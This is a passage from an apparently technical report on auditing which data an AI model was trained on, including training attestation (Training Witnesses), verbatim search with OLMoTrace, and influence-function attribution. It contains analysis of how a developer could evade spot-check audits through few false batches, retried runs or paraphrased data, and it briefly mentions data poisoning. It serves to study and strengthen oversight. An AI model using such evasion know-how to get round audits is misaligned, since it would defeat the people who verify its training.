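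Liang and colleagues instead prove that a model reaches a stated score on texts an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. This doesn't establish what the model trained on, but the score can be the model's loss on a single article, so the Courier could get a reliable figure for a membership test without seeing the weights.

| Source | What the developer proves | Reported cost of making the proof |
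|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Each adapter update used the committed data and weights | 122–249 seconds per step for models of 3–13 billion weights |
| Akgül and colleagues | The same, with batches drawn from a committed dataset under declared rules | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step; model size not reported |
| Namazi and colleagues | A signed dataset description is tied to the weight changes | Less than a second |
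| Liang and colleagues | A committed model reaches a stated score on chosen texts | 41–59 seconds for 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, counting only the main operations on a 512-token passage |

These figures come from different hardware and settings, so they can't be ranked. Still, Xia and colleagues estimate that proving one of Liao and colleagues' steps takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, proving a finetuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

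*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a different design could work for the largest models. The developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training, while an auditor's device hashed the traffic between machines. The auditor would then choose random parts of the run for the developer to prove. The paper estimates that this would add about 2–10% to training costs and that a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. Nobody has built it, and the design doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

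### Trusting the hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program can run without interference from the computer's owner. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program it ran. If a training program in this environment hashed each dataset as it read it, the statement could also identify the data. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, but the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the security of the protected area.

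Akgül and colleagues argue that trusted hardware alone can't establish which data a developer used. That is true if the chip verifies only the program. The argument is less persuasive if the program hashes everything it reads, though the starting weights would still need a separate record of how they were trained.

Countries checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty may be unwilling to trust one another's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash everything entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. But devices at the boundary don't observe the computation inside, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping the connections of individual AI chips as very difficult.

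A chip's workload could also provide evidence that a developer did not carry out a secret training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for "guarantee processors" that record the computing done. If declared work accounts for all of it, the developer had no capacity left for a secret run. This method would be better at exposing a large undeclared run than at exposing one extra article in a declared batch.

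### Training Witnesses

In September 2026 Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, presented a cheaper system that records every update to the weights but rechecks only a few. An attestation program runs alongside the training software on the developer's machines. It begins by recording hashes of the starting weights and of the code for an update. For each update, it then does the following:

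1. It hashes the batch of training text. It also hashes every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, so that others can later search for passages.
2. It records a sketch of the weights before and after the update. A sketch is a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights, which the program then hashes.
3. It decides at random whether to replay the update, usually with a probability of 1%. The random number depends on the records already made, so the developer can't know which updates are safe to falsify.
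4. If it replays the update, it runs the declared code again on the recorded batch. It compares the sketch of the result, one randomly chosen weight, and the optimiser state (running statistics that the training software uses to set the size of each change).
5. It signs the record and includes a hash of the previous one. Nobody can then remove or insert an update without breaking the chain.

The sketch makes it practical to record the weights at every step. For example, if a row has four weights, 3, 1, 2 and 5, a sketch could multiply each by 0.5 and add the results to get 5.5. Changing any one weight changes the sketch. To keep it at 5.5, a cheat would have to change at least two weights so that the changes cancel out, such as by raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1. The real system uses many such sums for each row, so a change must involve many weights to go undetected.

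Anyone can check whether a text was used by hashing its passages and searching the chain for the hashes. A match is evidence that the text was used. Because the chain has an entry for every update, the absence of a match is evidence that those exact passages were not used. Developers could use the same search to show that they had kept test questions out of training.

Sample code from Liu and Sharma sets the passage length at 32 tokens. With that setting, the Courier's 14 shared words would be too few to search for, but the newspaper could search for longer passages from the article. These could also match a copy on another website with a new headline, which a hash of the whole page would not match.

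Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of updates replayed, it nearly always detected added, removed or substituted data in amounts that earlier research found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. They also tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's outputs without changing its sketch, and the system detected every attempt they reported. In a run with 2.02 billion weights on two processors, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

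All of this depends on the attestation program, which runs on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and hide the signing keys inside it, and they assume that the developer can't copy, forge or alter its behaviour. Their mathematical guarantees depend on this assumption, although they suggest that a slower version could replace the disguised program with cryptographic proofs. They gave an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a record, and it failed. But a developer trying to win a lawsuit might have months, and Liu and Sharma did not commission a full professional security audit.

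### How much spot checks catch

If the program replays 1% of updates, each false update has a 99% chance of escaping. The chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is therefore:

1 − 0.99^*k*

This chance is about 95% with 300 false updates, about 10% with 10, and 1% with one. If the developer secretly trained on the Courier's article and all 40 copies in separate batches, making 41 false updates, it would be about 34%.

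A developer trying to avoid detection would use fewer batches. Suppose it wants to hide 2,000 Courier articles of 800 tokens each, or 1.6 million tokens in total. In batches of about 490,000 tokens, the size Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2, the articles would fit into four updates, and the chance of detection would be about 4%. Replaying more updates would raise that chance but take more compute. At a replay rate of 10%, the chance of catching at least one of 10 false updates would be about 65%.

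The developer must also have only one attempt. With 300 false updates, about one run in 20 would escape detection, so a developer that could secretly discard failed runs could keep trying until one passed. Liu and Sharma therefore require the auditor to register each run in advance and reject any run the developer abandons.

The calculation also assumes that a replay always exposes a false update. This is reasonable when the developer trains on undeclared text, because that normally alters the optimiser state, which the program compares in full. But a developer might change only the weights, in a way that leaves the sketch the same. A replay would then expose the change only if the one weight chosen at random was among those changed. If the developer had changed 1% of the weights, a replay would expose the update only 1% of the time, and the chance of catching at least one of 300 such updates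 would fall from 95% to about 3%. Liu and Sharma's failed attempts to evade the sketch suggest that useful changes of this kind are hard to find, but their general proof doesn't rule them out.

### What a sound record can miss

A developer can also alter the data before the program hashes it. For example, the developer could have another model paraphrase the Courier's article and then train on the paraphrase. Every record would be accurate, but a search for the newspaper's wording would find nothing. With a passage length of 32 tokens, changing one token in every 32 would prevent any match.

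Developers can't create these records afterwards for models they trained without them. If a developer kept the checkpoints and the order of the data, an auditor can still try replay and the overfitting test, as Choi and colleagues did with the published Pythia models. A new chain can begin with an existing model, but it will cover only the later training. Liu and Sharma make no claim about what the starting weights contain, so a finetuned model could have a flawless record and still reproduce an article from its undocumented pre-training.

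The largest current models are also much larger than those tested. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite open models with between 405 billion and about a trillion weights, at least 200 times as many as in Liu and Sharma's largest run. The time the system adds to training may not grow in proportion, because it can do some of its work while processors are waiting to exchange data, as they often do in large runs. But Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 processors, compared with two in the tests, and runs of that size often stop when hardware fails and resume from a checkpoint. The rule against abandoned runs would therefore need an exception for genuine failures, written so that a dishonest developer couldn't exploit it.

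## Searching the training data for the words of an output

An auditor who has the training data, and good reason to believe the developer used it, can search it for the words of an answer. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Olmo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, on about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, which would take far too long to scan for every answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds matching passages within seconds, using an index that Ai2 builds in advance.

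### A sorted list of suffixes

The index is a suffix array. Suppose the entire training data is one sentence of nine words: "the river rose and the river burst its banks". A suffix is the text from any one word to the end, so this sentence has nine suffixes. A program sorts them alphabetically and stores the number of the word where each one starts:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
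| 1 | 4 | and the river burst its banks |
| 2 | 9 | banks |
| 3 | 7 | burst its banks |
| 4 | 8 | its banks |
| 5 | 6 | river burst its banks |
| 6 | 2 | river rose and the river burst its banks |
| 7 | 3 | rose and the river burst its banks |
| 8 | 5 | the river burst its banks |
| 9 | 1 | the river rose and the river burst its banks |

Every phrase in the sentence is the beginning of some suffix, and suffixes that begin alike are next to each other in the list. To find "the river", the program starts in the middle of the list, at row 5, which begins with "river". "The" comes after "river" in the alphabet, so the program discards rows 1 to 5 and looks in the middle of the rest. It soon reaches rows 8 and 9, which both begin with "the river", so the phrase occurs twice, at words 5 and 1. Each step halves the number of rows left to search, so searching a trillion entries takes only about 40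 steps.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) is a search engine built on this principle. It stores 7 bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the sorted list. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine, and the engine then counted a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. At 7 bytes per token, Olmo 2's data needs about 32 terabytes of disk space.

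The array is also useful when a phrase is missing. If a model writes "the river flooded the town", the sentence would belong between rows 8 and 9, because "flooded" falls alphabetically between "burst" and "rose". Both neighbours share the opening words "the river" with the model's sentence, and no other suffix can share more. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match that starts at a given word, without a separate search for every possible length.

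### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest run of tokens starting at each word of the answer that occurs verbatim in the training data. A run can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and the tool drops any run that lies inside another.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To score a run, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and a lower product means a more distinctive run. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻⁸. Two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁰, so the tool would prefer the shorter run.
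3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping runs into one highlighted passage, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's question together with the answer.

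Liu, Blanton and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens. The steps took 4.46 seconds per answer on a server without AI chips. Liu, the tool's lead researcher, adds in the thesis *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025) that the selected runs averaged 10.4 tokens and that 96.7% of the retrieved documents came from pre-training.

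A document can share a run of words with an answer and still be about something else. A human expert rated the first five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top document averaged 1.90 and the first five 1.43. GPT-4o's ratings on the same scale mostly agreed with the expert's, so the team used them to improve the tool's settings. With the final settings, 63% of the top documents scored 2 or 3, and the rest weren't clearly on topic. The team had tuned the tool on the same conversations it used for this result.

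### What 41 matches establish

Suppose an auditor has an index of everything the flood model trained on. Suppose also that the 14 words are "the water took the bakery first, then the school, then the bridge to Milton", which is more unusual than the stock phrase about police and higher ground. A search of the index finds these words in 41 documents, the Courier's own page and the 40 copies.

OLMoTrace would display only ten of these, so the Courier's page would have about a 24% chance of appearing. The auditor should query the index directly to get every match. The display can also mislead because it merges overlapping runs. If one document contains words 1 to 9 and another contains words 6 to 14, the display highlights all 14 words, although no document contains all of them.

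The auditor can conclude that the 14 words were in the training data. If the index keeps web addresses, as Ai2's does for most pre-training documents, the auditor can also confirm that the Courier's own page was there.

The search can't establish which of the 41 documents affected the answer, or whether any of them did, because it compares texts without examining the model's weights. If a person typed the same 120 words without using the model, the search would return the same 41 documents. The ranking doesn't help either, because one copy may rank above another only because of the other text on its page. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an output or as citations for it.

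Still, a match this specific is unlikely to be a coincidence. The model probably learned the sentence from the article in some form, unless the chatbot retrieved a copy while answering or the user pasted the sentence into the question. An investigator could check for both with a log of the model's full input, but couldn't use it to determine which copy in the training data influenced the output. Duplicates also make it harder to estimate each document's influence by other methods.

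### Common phrases

Writers often repeat one another's phrases without copying. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with 360 billion tokens of other text, from which they had removed any document that overlapped heavily with the first set. For the median token in the human-written documents, the six-token sequence before it also appeared in the other text. Olmo 2's training data is more than ten times as large, so even longer sequences will match by chance.

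Texts also share rare phrases more than one might expect. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University and colleagues looked for expressions that appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's web data. Such expressions covered 41.6% of the words in top-selling self-published books with substantial text that a detector attributed to AI, and 37.2% in similar books with no detected AI text. The difference may reflect something about AI writing, but the second figure matters more to an auditor, because it shows how much rare phrasing books can share with earlier books without any sign of AI. The auditor in the Courier case should therefore run the same search on flood reports that the model didn't write, to see how often they produce matches as long and as rare.

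### Changed words, translation and combined facts

An exact match ends at the first changed word. If the model replaced "school" with "library", the search would find "the water took the bakery first, then the" and "then the bridge to Milton", two fragments that are each less distinctive than the full sentence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this effect in computer code after identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions, were renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed identifier. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it fell roughly 30 to 45 percentage points behind on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because the new names had broken the passages into short fragments that many documents shared.

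Newer search methods can also find text that differs somewhat from the query. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) combines a suffix array with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program lists words similar to "olympics" that occur in the data, extends each with words similar to "gold", and discards every combination that never occurs. It then does the same for "medal". Without this pruning, the number of combinations would grow exponentially with query length. The method also allows for added or missing words. It searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for 95% of queries.

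A softer search would find the sentence with "library" in it, but it also returns more passages that mean something else. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62 out of 1, although they report different results. And because the method depends on word order, it could easily miss a paraphrase that rearranges the whole sentence.

Translation removes nearly all of the matching text. If the Courier's article is in English and the model answers in French, the two texts may share only names and numbers. Even without translation, little text may match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on Olmo 2's answers to moral questions in English and other languages, and found little verbatim overlap in any language. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. The decision is the part of an answer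 that people most want to trace, but it may be too short to contain a distinctive phrase.

A model can also combine facts from different documents. Suppose the flood answer reports that the river rose a metre above its previous record. The Courier gave the new height and a government table gave the old one, but no document compared the two. A phrase search would find no match for the claim, even though both sources may have been necessary for the answer.

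### Which models the public can search

Ai2 released OLMoTrace in April 2025 for three of its models, including Olmo 2 32B Instruct. Willison quotes Ai2's later announcement that the tool also works with Olmo 3, and in July 2026 Ai2 described it as covering its "fully open Olmo models". A search for verbatim matches cannot provide the "full traceability back to training data" that *Olmo 3* advertises.

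The method works for any provider that has its full training data, so a company with a closed model could build the same kind of index. It could answer queries without publishing the data, though the results might expose personal information or copyrighted text. Some similar-looking features search other sources. The "double-check response" button in Google's Gemini app, for example, highlights parts of an answer and shows similar web pages, but it finds them in Google's current search results, not in Gemini's training data, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues explain.

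Without access to the training data, the Courier can search public web crawls, from which developers take much of their text. Liu describes an engine, infini-gram mini, that needs about a twelfth of the storage of the original. It indexes 83 terabytes of text, including the Common Crawl web archive's snapshots from January to July 2025. If the flood article is in those snapshots, any developer who used them could have trained on it, but may have filtered it out.

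### Finding support in different words

Suppose only the Courier's reporter had uncovered that the council had known about a crack in the flood wall since March, and the model reports this in its own words. The auditor needs to find documents that support the claim, whatever their wording. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested how well software can do this.

To know which documents were the correct sources, Li and colleagues used facts that existed nowhere else. Three language models wrote FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places, events and other subjects. Li and colleagues wrote five questions for each article, with answers of no more than five words. They also had each article rewritten in several ways. Versions that kept the facts but changed the wording or the surrounding text counted as correct sources. Other versions,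 called anti-documents, kept the topic and most of the wording but removed or altered the facts needed for the answers. An anti-document for the Courier's article would describe the same flood in nearly the same sentences but leave out the crack in the wall.

Li and colleagues further trained nine open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and their variants but not on the questions. They then asked the models the questions plainly and in four disguised forms. For each answer, the software ranked the documents and succeeded if a correct source was among the first ten.

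They compared eleven existing search methods with two of their own, SteerFuse and ScoringModel. Most of the existing methods turn texts into lists of numbers and look for documents close in meaning to the answer, or to the question and answer together. SteerFuse combines one of these methods with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal state as it reads each document. ScoringModel is a small neural network trained on answers with known sources, with anti-documents included as wrong choices. It was tested on articles whose sources weren't among its training examples.

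| How the question was asked | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones, and a key to decode them | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

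The figures are the share of answers with a correct source among the first ten documents, averaged over the nine models. MinHash, which compared overlapping wording, never exceeded 0.5%, because the short answers share little text with an article. ScoringModel did much better, but an auditor would still have to read several documents for each answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, ScoringModel ranked a correct source first for 56.2% of the plain questions and 9.2% of the indirect ones.

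These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work in a real investigation. FakeWiki is tiny compared with the 3.2 billion documents behind Olmo 2, and ScoringModel needs training examples with known sources, which an auditor of a commercial model would rarely have. Many of the methods also take the question as input. If it names an invented town, they can find the town's article from the question alone. In the Courier case, they would likewise favour articles about the flood if the question mentioned it, and the 40 copies could fill all ten places.

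Even a correct result would show only that a document supports the model's answer. The Courier's article supports the claim about the flood wall whether or not the developer trained on it. In FakeWiki, the supporting documents were also the models' only source for the invented facts, but a real model might have learned about the crack from leaked council minutes that nobody included in the search. The test also doesn't identify which version of an article a model learned from, because the original and its faithful rewrites all count as correct. The models apparently trained on the anti-documents too, so one of these near-copies could have helped a model learn about an invented town and still count as a wrong source. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high rank as evidence of support among the documents searched, and warn against treating it as proof that a document caused the answer.

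## Estimating which training documents shaped an output

Training-data attribution estimates which, if any, of the 41 pages with the bakery sentence affected the answer. It gives each training example an influence score, an estimate of how much that example changed a particular output.

### Leaving one document out

Most methods try to estimate a document's leave-one-out effect. Suppose a developer trains the flood model once on all its data and once on everything except the Courier's page. Given the question and the answer up to that point, the first model gives the 14 words a probability of 2%, and the second gives them 1%. Researchers usually compare the logarithms of these probabilities, because a passage's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Leaving out the page lowers the log probability by 0.69, which is the page's leave-one-out effect. An effect of zero would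 mean the page made no difference, and a negative effect would mean it made the words less likely.

Measuring a document's effect by retraining the model without it takes one extra training run per document, which would mean 3.2 billion runs for Olmo 2. Another definition, the Shapley value from game theory, averages a document's effect over every possible selection of the other documents. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes 2^*n* runs for *n* documents, or about 10^30 runs for 100 documents. Researchers can instead train on random subsets and fit scores to the results, but accurate scores may still take tens or hundreds of thousands of runs, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023).

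Koh and Liang (2017) showed in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* how to estimate a training example's effect on a model's output without retraining the model. They adapted influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s, to modern machine learning.

### The influence function

The derivation makes one document count slightly less in training and works out how the model would change:

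1. Assume that training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss. The gradient of the average loss is then zero, because the pulls of the individual documents on the weights cancel out.
2. Reduce the document's share of the average by a small amount, ε. Its pull weakens, the pulls no longer cancel, and the lowest point moves.
3. Calculate how far the weights must move to reach the new lowest point. This depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. The same push moves the weights a long way along a flat valley floor but only a little way up a steep side. For a model with many weights, the curvature is a table called the Hessian (*H*), with a row and a column for each weight. Each entry gives the change in the slope for one weight when another weight moves. If *g* is the document's gradient, the weights move by about ε ×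 *H*⁻¹*g*, where multiplying by *H*⁻¹ is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature.
4. Remove the document completely. Each of *n* documents has a share of 1/*n*, so ε is 1/*n*.
5. Multiply the movement of the weights by *q*, the gradient of the output's log probability:

change in log probability ≈ (1/*n*) × *q* · *H*⁻¹*g*

The dot means that the software multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. Reversing the sign of the result gives the document's influence score, so a positive score means the document made the output more likely.

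Koh and Liang interpret *H*⁻¹ as a measure of the other training examples' resistance to the removal. For the Courier's own page, much of that resistance would come from the 40 copies.

### A model with one weight

The formula is easy to check on a model whose only weight is its estimate of a typical number. The training data is 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number is half the squared distance from the estimate. The average loss is lowest when the estimate equals the mean, 4.

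When the estimate is 4, the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. Removing 10 should therefore change the estimate by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. But the actual estimate without 10 is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

The formula removed the pull of the number 10 but kept its contribution to the curvature. Each of the four numbers contributes ¼, so without 10 the curvature is ¾. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives −2, the correct change. Koh and Liang's derivation includes this correction at an intermediate step, then drops it because it is negligible when ε is very small. The error is large here because 10 is a quarter of the data, but it will usually be tiny when removing one document in a billion.

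It can matter more when several documents are removed. Most methods estimate their joint effect by adding up their scores. In the toy model, adding the scores for 3 and 10 gives a predicted mean of 2.75 after both are removed, but the actual mean of the remaining numbers is 1.5. An auditor who adds up the scores of all 41 flood pages could similarly underestimate their joint effect, since together the pages may supply much of the curvature that keeps the sentence from changing.

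The formula's assumptions also fail for language models. The curvature of the loss changes as the weights change, developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, the formula divides by almost zero and predicts an enormous change. Software therefore adds a small constant, called damping, to the curvature.

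Influence scores approximate what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model for one document while keeping its weights and predictions close to what they were. A newspaper's lawyer would want to know what a model trained from scratch without the article would have written. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that these are different questions, and the answers can differ. The next section covers how closely the scores match real retraining.

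### Compressing the curvature: EK-FAC

A model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10^21 entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by approximating *H*⁻¹*q* step by step, but their software had to repeat this for every output. Each approximation could take thousands of steps on a large model.

Grosse and colleagues used a shortcut called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer of the model separately and describes the layer's curvature with two smaller tables. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The software uses these tables to find a set of independent directions, then measures the curvature along each one.

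A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights. Its full curvature table would have 4.5 × 10^15 entries. EK-FAC instead stores about 350 million numbers, a little over five times the number of weights.

The software has to fit these tables only once for each model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to models trained in several stages. Fitting took about 1.2 hours for a test model with under two million analysed weights, and scoring then took less than four seconds.

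With large collections of text, computing gradients becomes the main expense. The software must compute one for every passage it scores, and doing so for an entire pre-training corpus costs about as much as pre-training. Grosse and colleagues estimated that cost at millions of dollars for the models of 2023. Instead of the whole corpus, they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, about 5 billion tokens, using models with up to 52 billion weights. They compressed the gradients of many outputs to fit them in memory together, then compared each passage with all the outputs at once.

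### Shrinking the gradients: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Storing the gradients for all the training data would let an auditor trace a new output without processing the corpus again. But the gradient for one passage contains as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that takes 32 gigabytes per passage at four bytes per number.

Random projection makes gradients small enough to store. The software multiplies each gradient, a long list of numbers, by a table of random numbers to get a shorter list of, say, 4,096 numbers, each a random mixture of all the originals. Gradients that pointed in similar directions usually still do afterward, so the short lists can replace the long ones in the influence formula. The Hessian also shrinks, to a 4,096 by 4,096 table.

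TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, treats the trained model as a logistic regression, a much simpler model for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. The resulting calculation, as *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes it, compares the projected gradient of the output with those of the training examples, corrects for how the training gradients vary together, and gives less weight to examples the model already predicted confidently. Park and colleagues average the scores over a few trained models. They used TRAK on a language model with 300 million weights, and other researchers have since used it on one with 4 billion.

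The random table used for projection can itself be too large. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculate that an ordinary table would take up 128 terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights if each gradient were reduced to 4,000 numbers. Their method, LoGra, shrinks each layer's inputs and output gradients separately and combines the results, so it never builds the full gradient. Its projection tables take up about one gigabyte. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and a dataset of one billion tokens, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC, mostly because it reuses stored gradients. Choe and colleagues estimate that computing those gradients in the first place often costs more than a million dollars for a full pre-training corpus.

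TrackStar also stores projected gradients, but it first rescales them using statistics the training software kept on the size of past gradients. It then gives every gradient the same length, which stops passages with unusually large gradients from dominating the results. Its developers applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and a pre-training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens.

A projected gradient of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Olmo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would make about 9 billion passages of 512 tokens, and storing one projected gradient for each passage would take about 74 terabytes, compared with 32 terabytes for the phrase index. Methods that keep a list of this length for every layer would need many times more.

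### Following the training path

All of these calculations can work from the finished model. But the Courier's article affected the weights at particular points in training, and later updates may have strengthened or erased the effect. Other methods therefore use checkpoints from the training run.

TracIn, the simplest method, estimates how much training on a document lowered the loss on an output. At each checkpoint, it computes the gradient of the loss on the document and the gradient of the loss on the output, then multiplies their dot product by the learning rate. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the learning rate is 0.01. The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so one training step on the document lowers the loss on the output by about 0.05. TracIn adds up these amounts over the checkpoints. It doesn't require a Hessian, but it ignores how later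 training steps alter the effect of earlier ones.

Unrolling includes those later steps. With ordinary gradient descent, each later step multiplies the earlier change by (1 − learning rate × curvature). At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step keeps 80% of the change, leaving about 11% after ten steps. In a direction with no curvature, the full change would persist. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that modern models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that also carries information about past gradients from step to step. They derived a version of unrolling for AdamW but found that errors still grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

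An unrolled score is also narrower. It estimates the effect of leaving a document out of one training step while the rest of the run follows the same schedule. If the flood article appeared in 41 batches, it would get 41 scores.

Full unrolling requires a lot of computation. SOURCE, an approximate version, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one. MAGIC avoids that approximation by replaying the run and working backwards through every step. This gives an exact derivative, which measures the effect of making a document count very slightly less. Removing the document completely can still have a somewhat different effect than the derivative predicts, as it did in the toy model.

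Keeping the model's state after every training step would take a huge amount of storage, so the original version of MAGIC keeps only a few states and recomputes the rest. Quirke and colleagues added a version that stores more but computes less. Its storage grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a run 100 times as long needs about ten times as many saved states. They used MAGIC on a 7-billion-weight model that they had finetuned on 130 million tokens by training only an adapter. Replaying the full pre-training of a large model would take far more computation, and outsiders rarely have the code, settings and data order they would need.

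### Moving the model toward and away from the answer

The influence formula is symmetric, so swapping the document and the output doesn't change the size of the score. Researchers can therefore estimate influence in reverse, by asking which training documents the model would predict differently if it were trained a little more on its own output.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) estimate which training passages shaped an answer by using two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the answer more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. They limit how much the copies forget by using an estimate of each weight's importance to the original training data. They then measure the loss of every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the size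 of the difference. If the loss on the Courier's article were 2.9 in one copy and 3.3 in the other, its score would be 0.4. Because the method ignores the sign of the difference, the ranking does not show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely.

This method avoids computing gradients for individual passages when tracing an answer, though it needs some gradients beforehand to estimate the importance of the weights. Running a model on a passage takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so running two copies over the corpus takes about two-thirds of the computation of a full training pass. The software must repeat this for every new answer, whereas stored projected gradients can be reused. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-style models trained on at most 230 million tokens, so its performance on a large corpus is unknown.

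| Method | What it stores | Access needed besides weights and training data | Main cost | Example of a large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Curvature tables for each layer | None | One fit per model, then a gradient for every passage searched | 52 billion weights; at least 10 million passages |
| TRAK | A projected gradient for each example | Preferably several trained versions of the model | Gradients for every example in each version | 4 billion weights; about 5,000 finetuning documents |
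| LoGra | Projected gradients for each layer and example | None | One reusable gradient pass over the data | 8 billion weights; 1 billion tokens |
| TrackStar | Rescaled projected gradients | Optimiser statistics, if available | One reusable gradient pass over the data | 8 billion weights; over 160 billion tokens |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Checkpoints and learning rates | Gradients for every example at every checkpoint | 4 billion weights; about 5,000 finetuning documents |
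| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with curvature tables | Checkpoints and learning rates | A fit and a gradient pass for each segment | 4 billion weights; about 5,000 finetuning documents |
| MAGIC | Saved states for replaying the run | Training code, settings and data order | A replay of training, worked backwards for each output | 7 billion weights, adapter only; 130 million tokens |
| Bidirectional optimisation | Two altered copies of the model and one importance value per weight | None | Two readings of the corpus for each output | GPT-2-style model; 230 million tokens |

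The runs with 4 billion weights come from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), in which Yu, Wang and colleagues finetuned adapters on invented facts.

### What the calculations cost in 2026

Two open-source libraries have made these methods easier to use. Bergson, from Quirke and colleagues, includes the first public implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer library that can record gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code.

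Liu and colleagues compared the two libraries on a single B200, a recent AI chip. They trained three models on 512 passages of 128 tokens and traced 64 outputs. The times below exclude training. The EK-FAC results come from dattri-LLM and the others from Bergson.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with projection | 15 seconds | 50 seconds | 2 minutes |
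| EK-FAC without projection | 17 seconds | 7 minutes | 57 minutes |
| TrackStar | 34 seconds | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| SOURCE | 14 minutes | 7.8 hours | Not enough disk space |
| MAGIC | 21 minutes | Not enough GPU memory | Not enough GPU memory |

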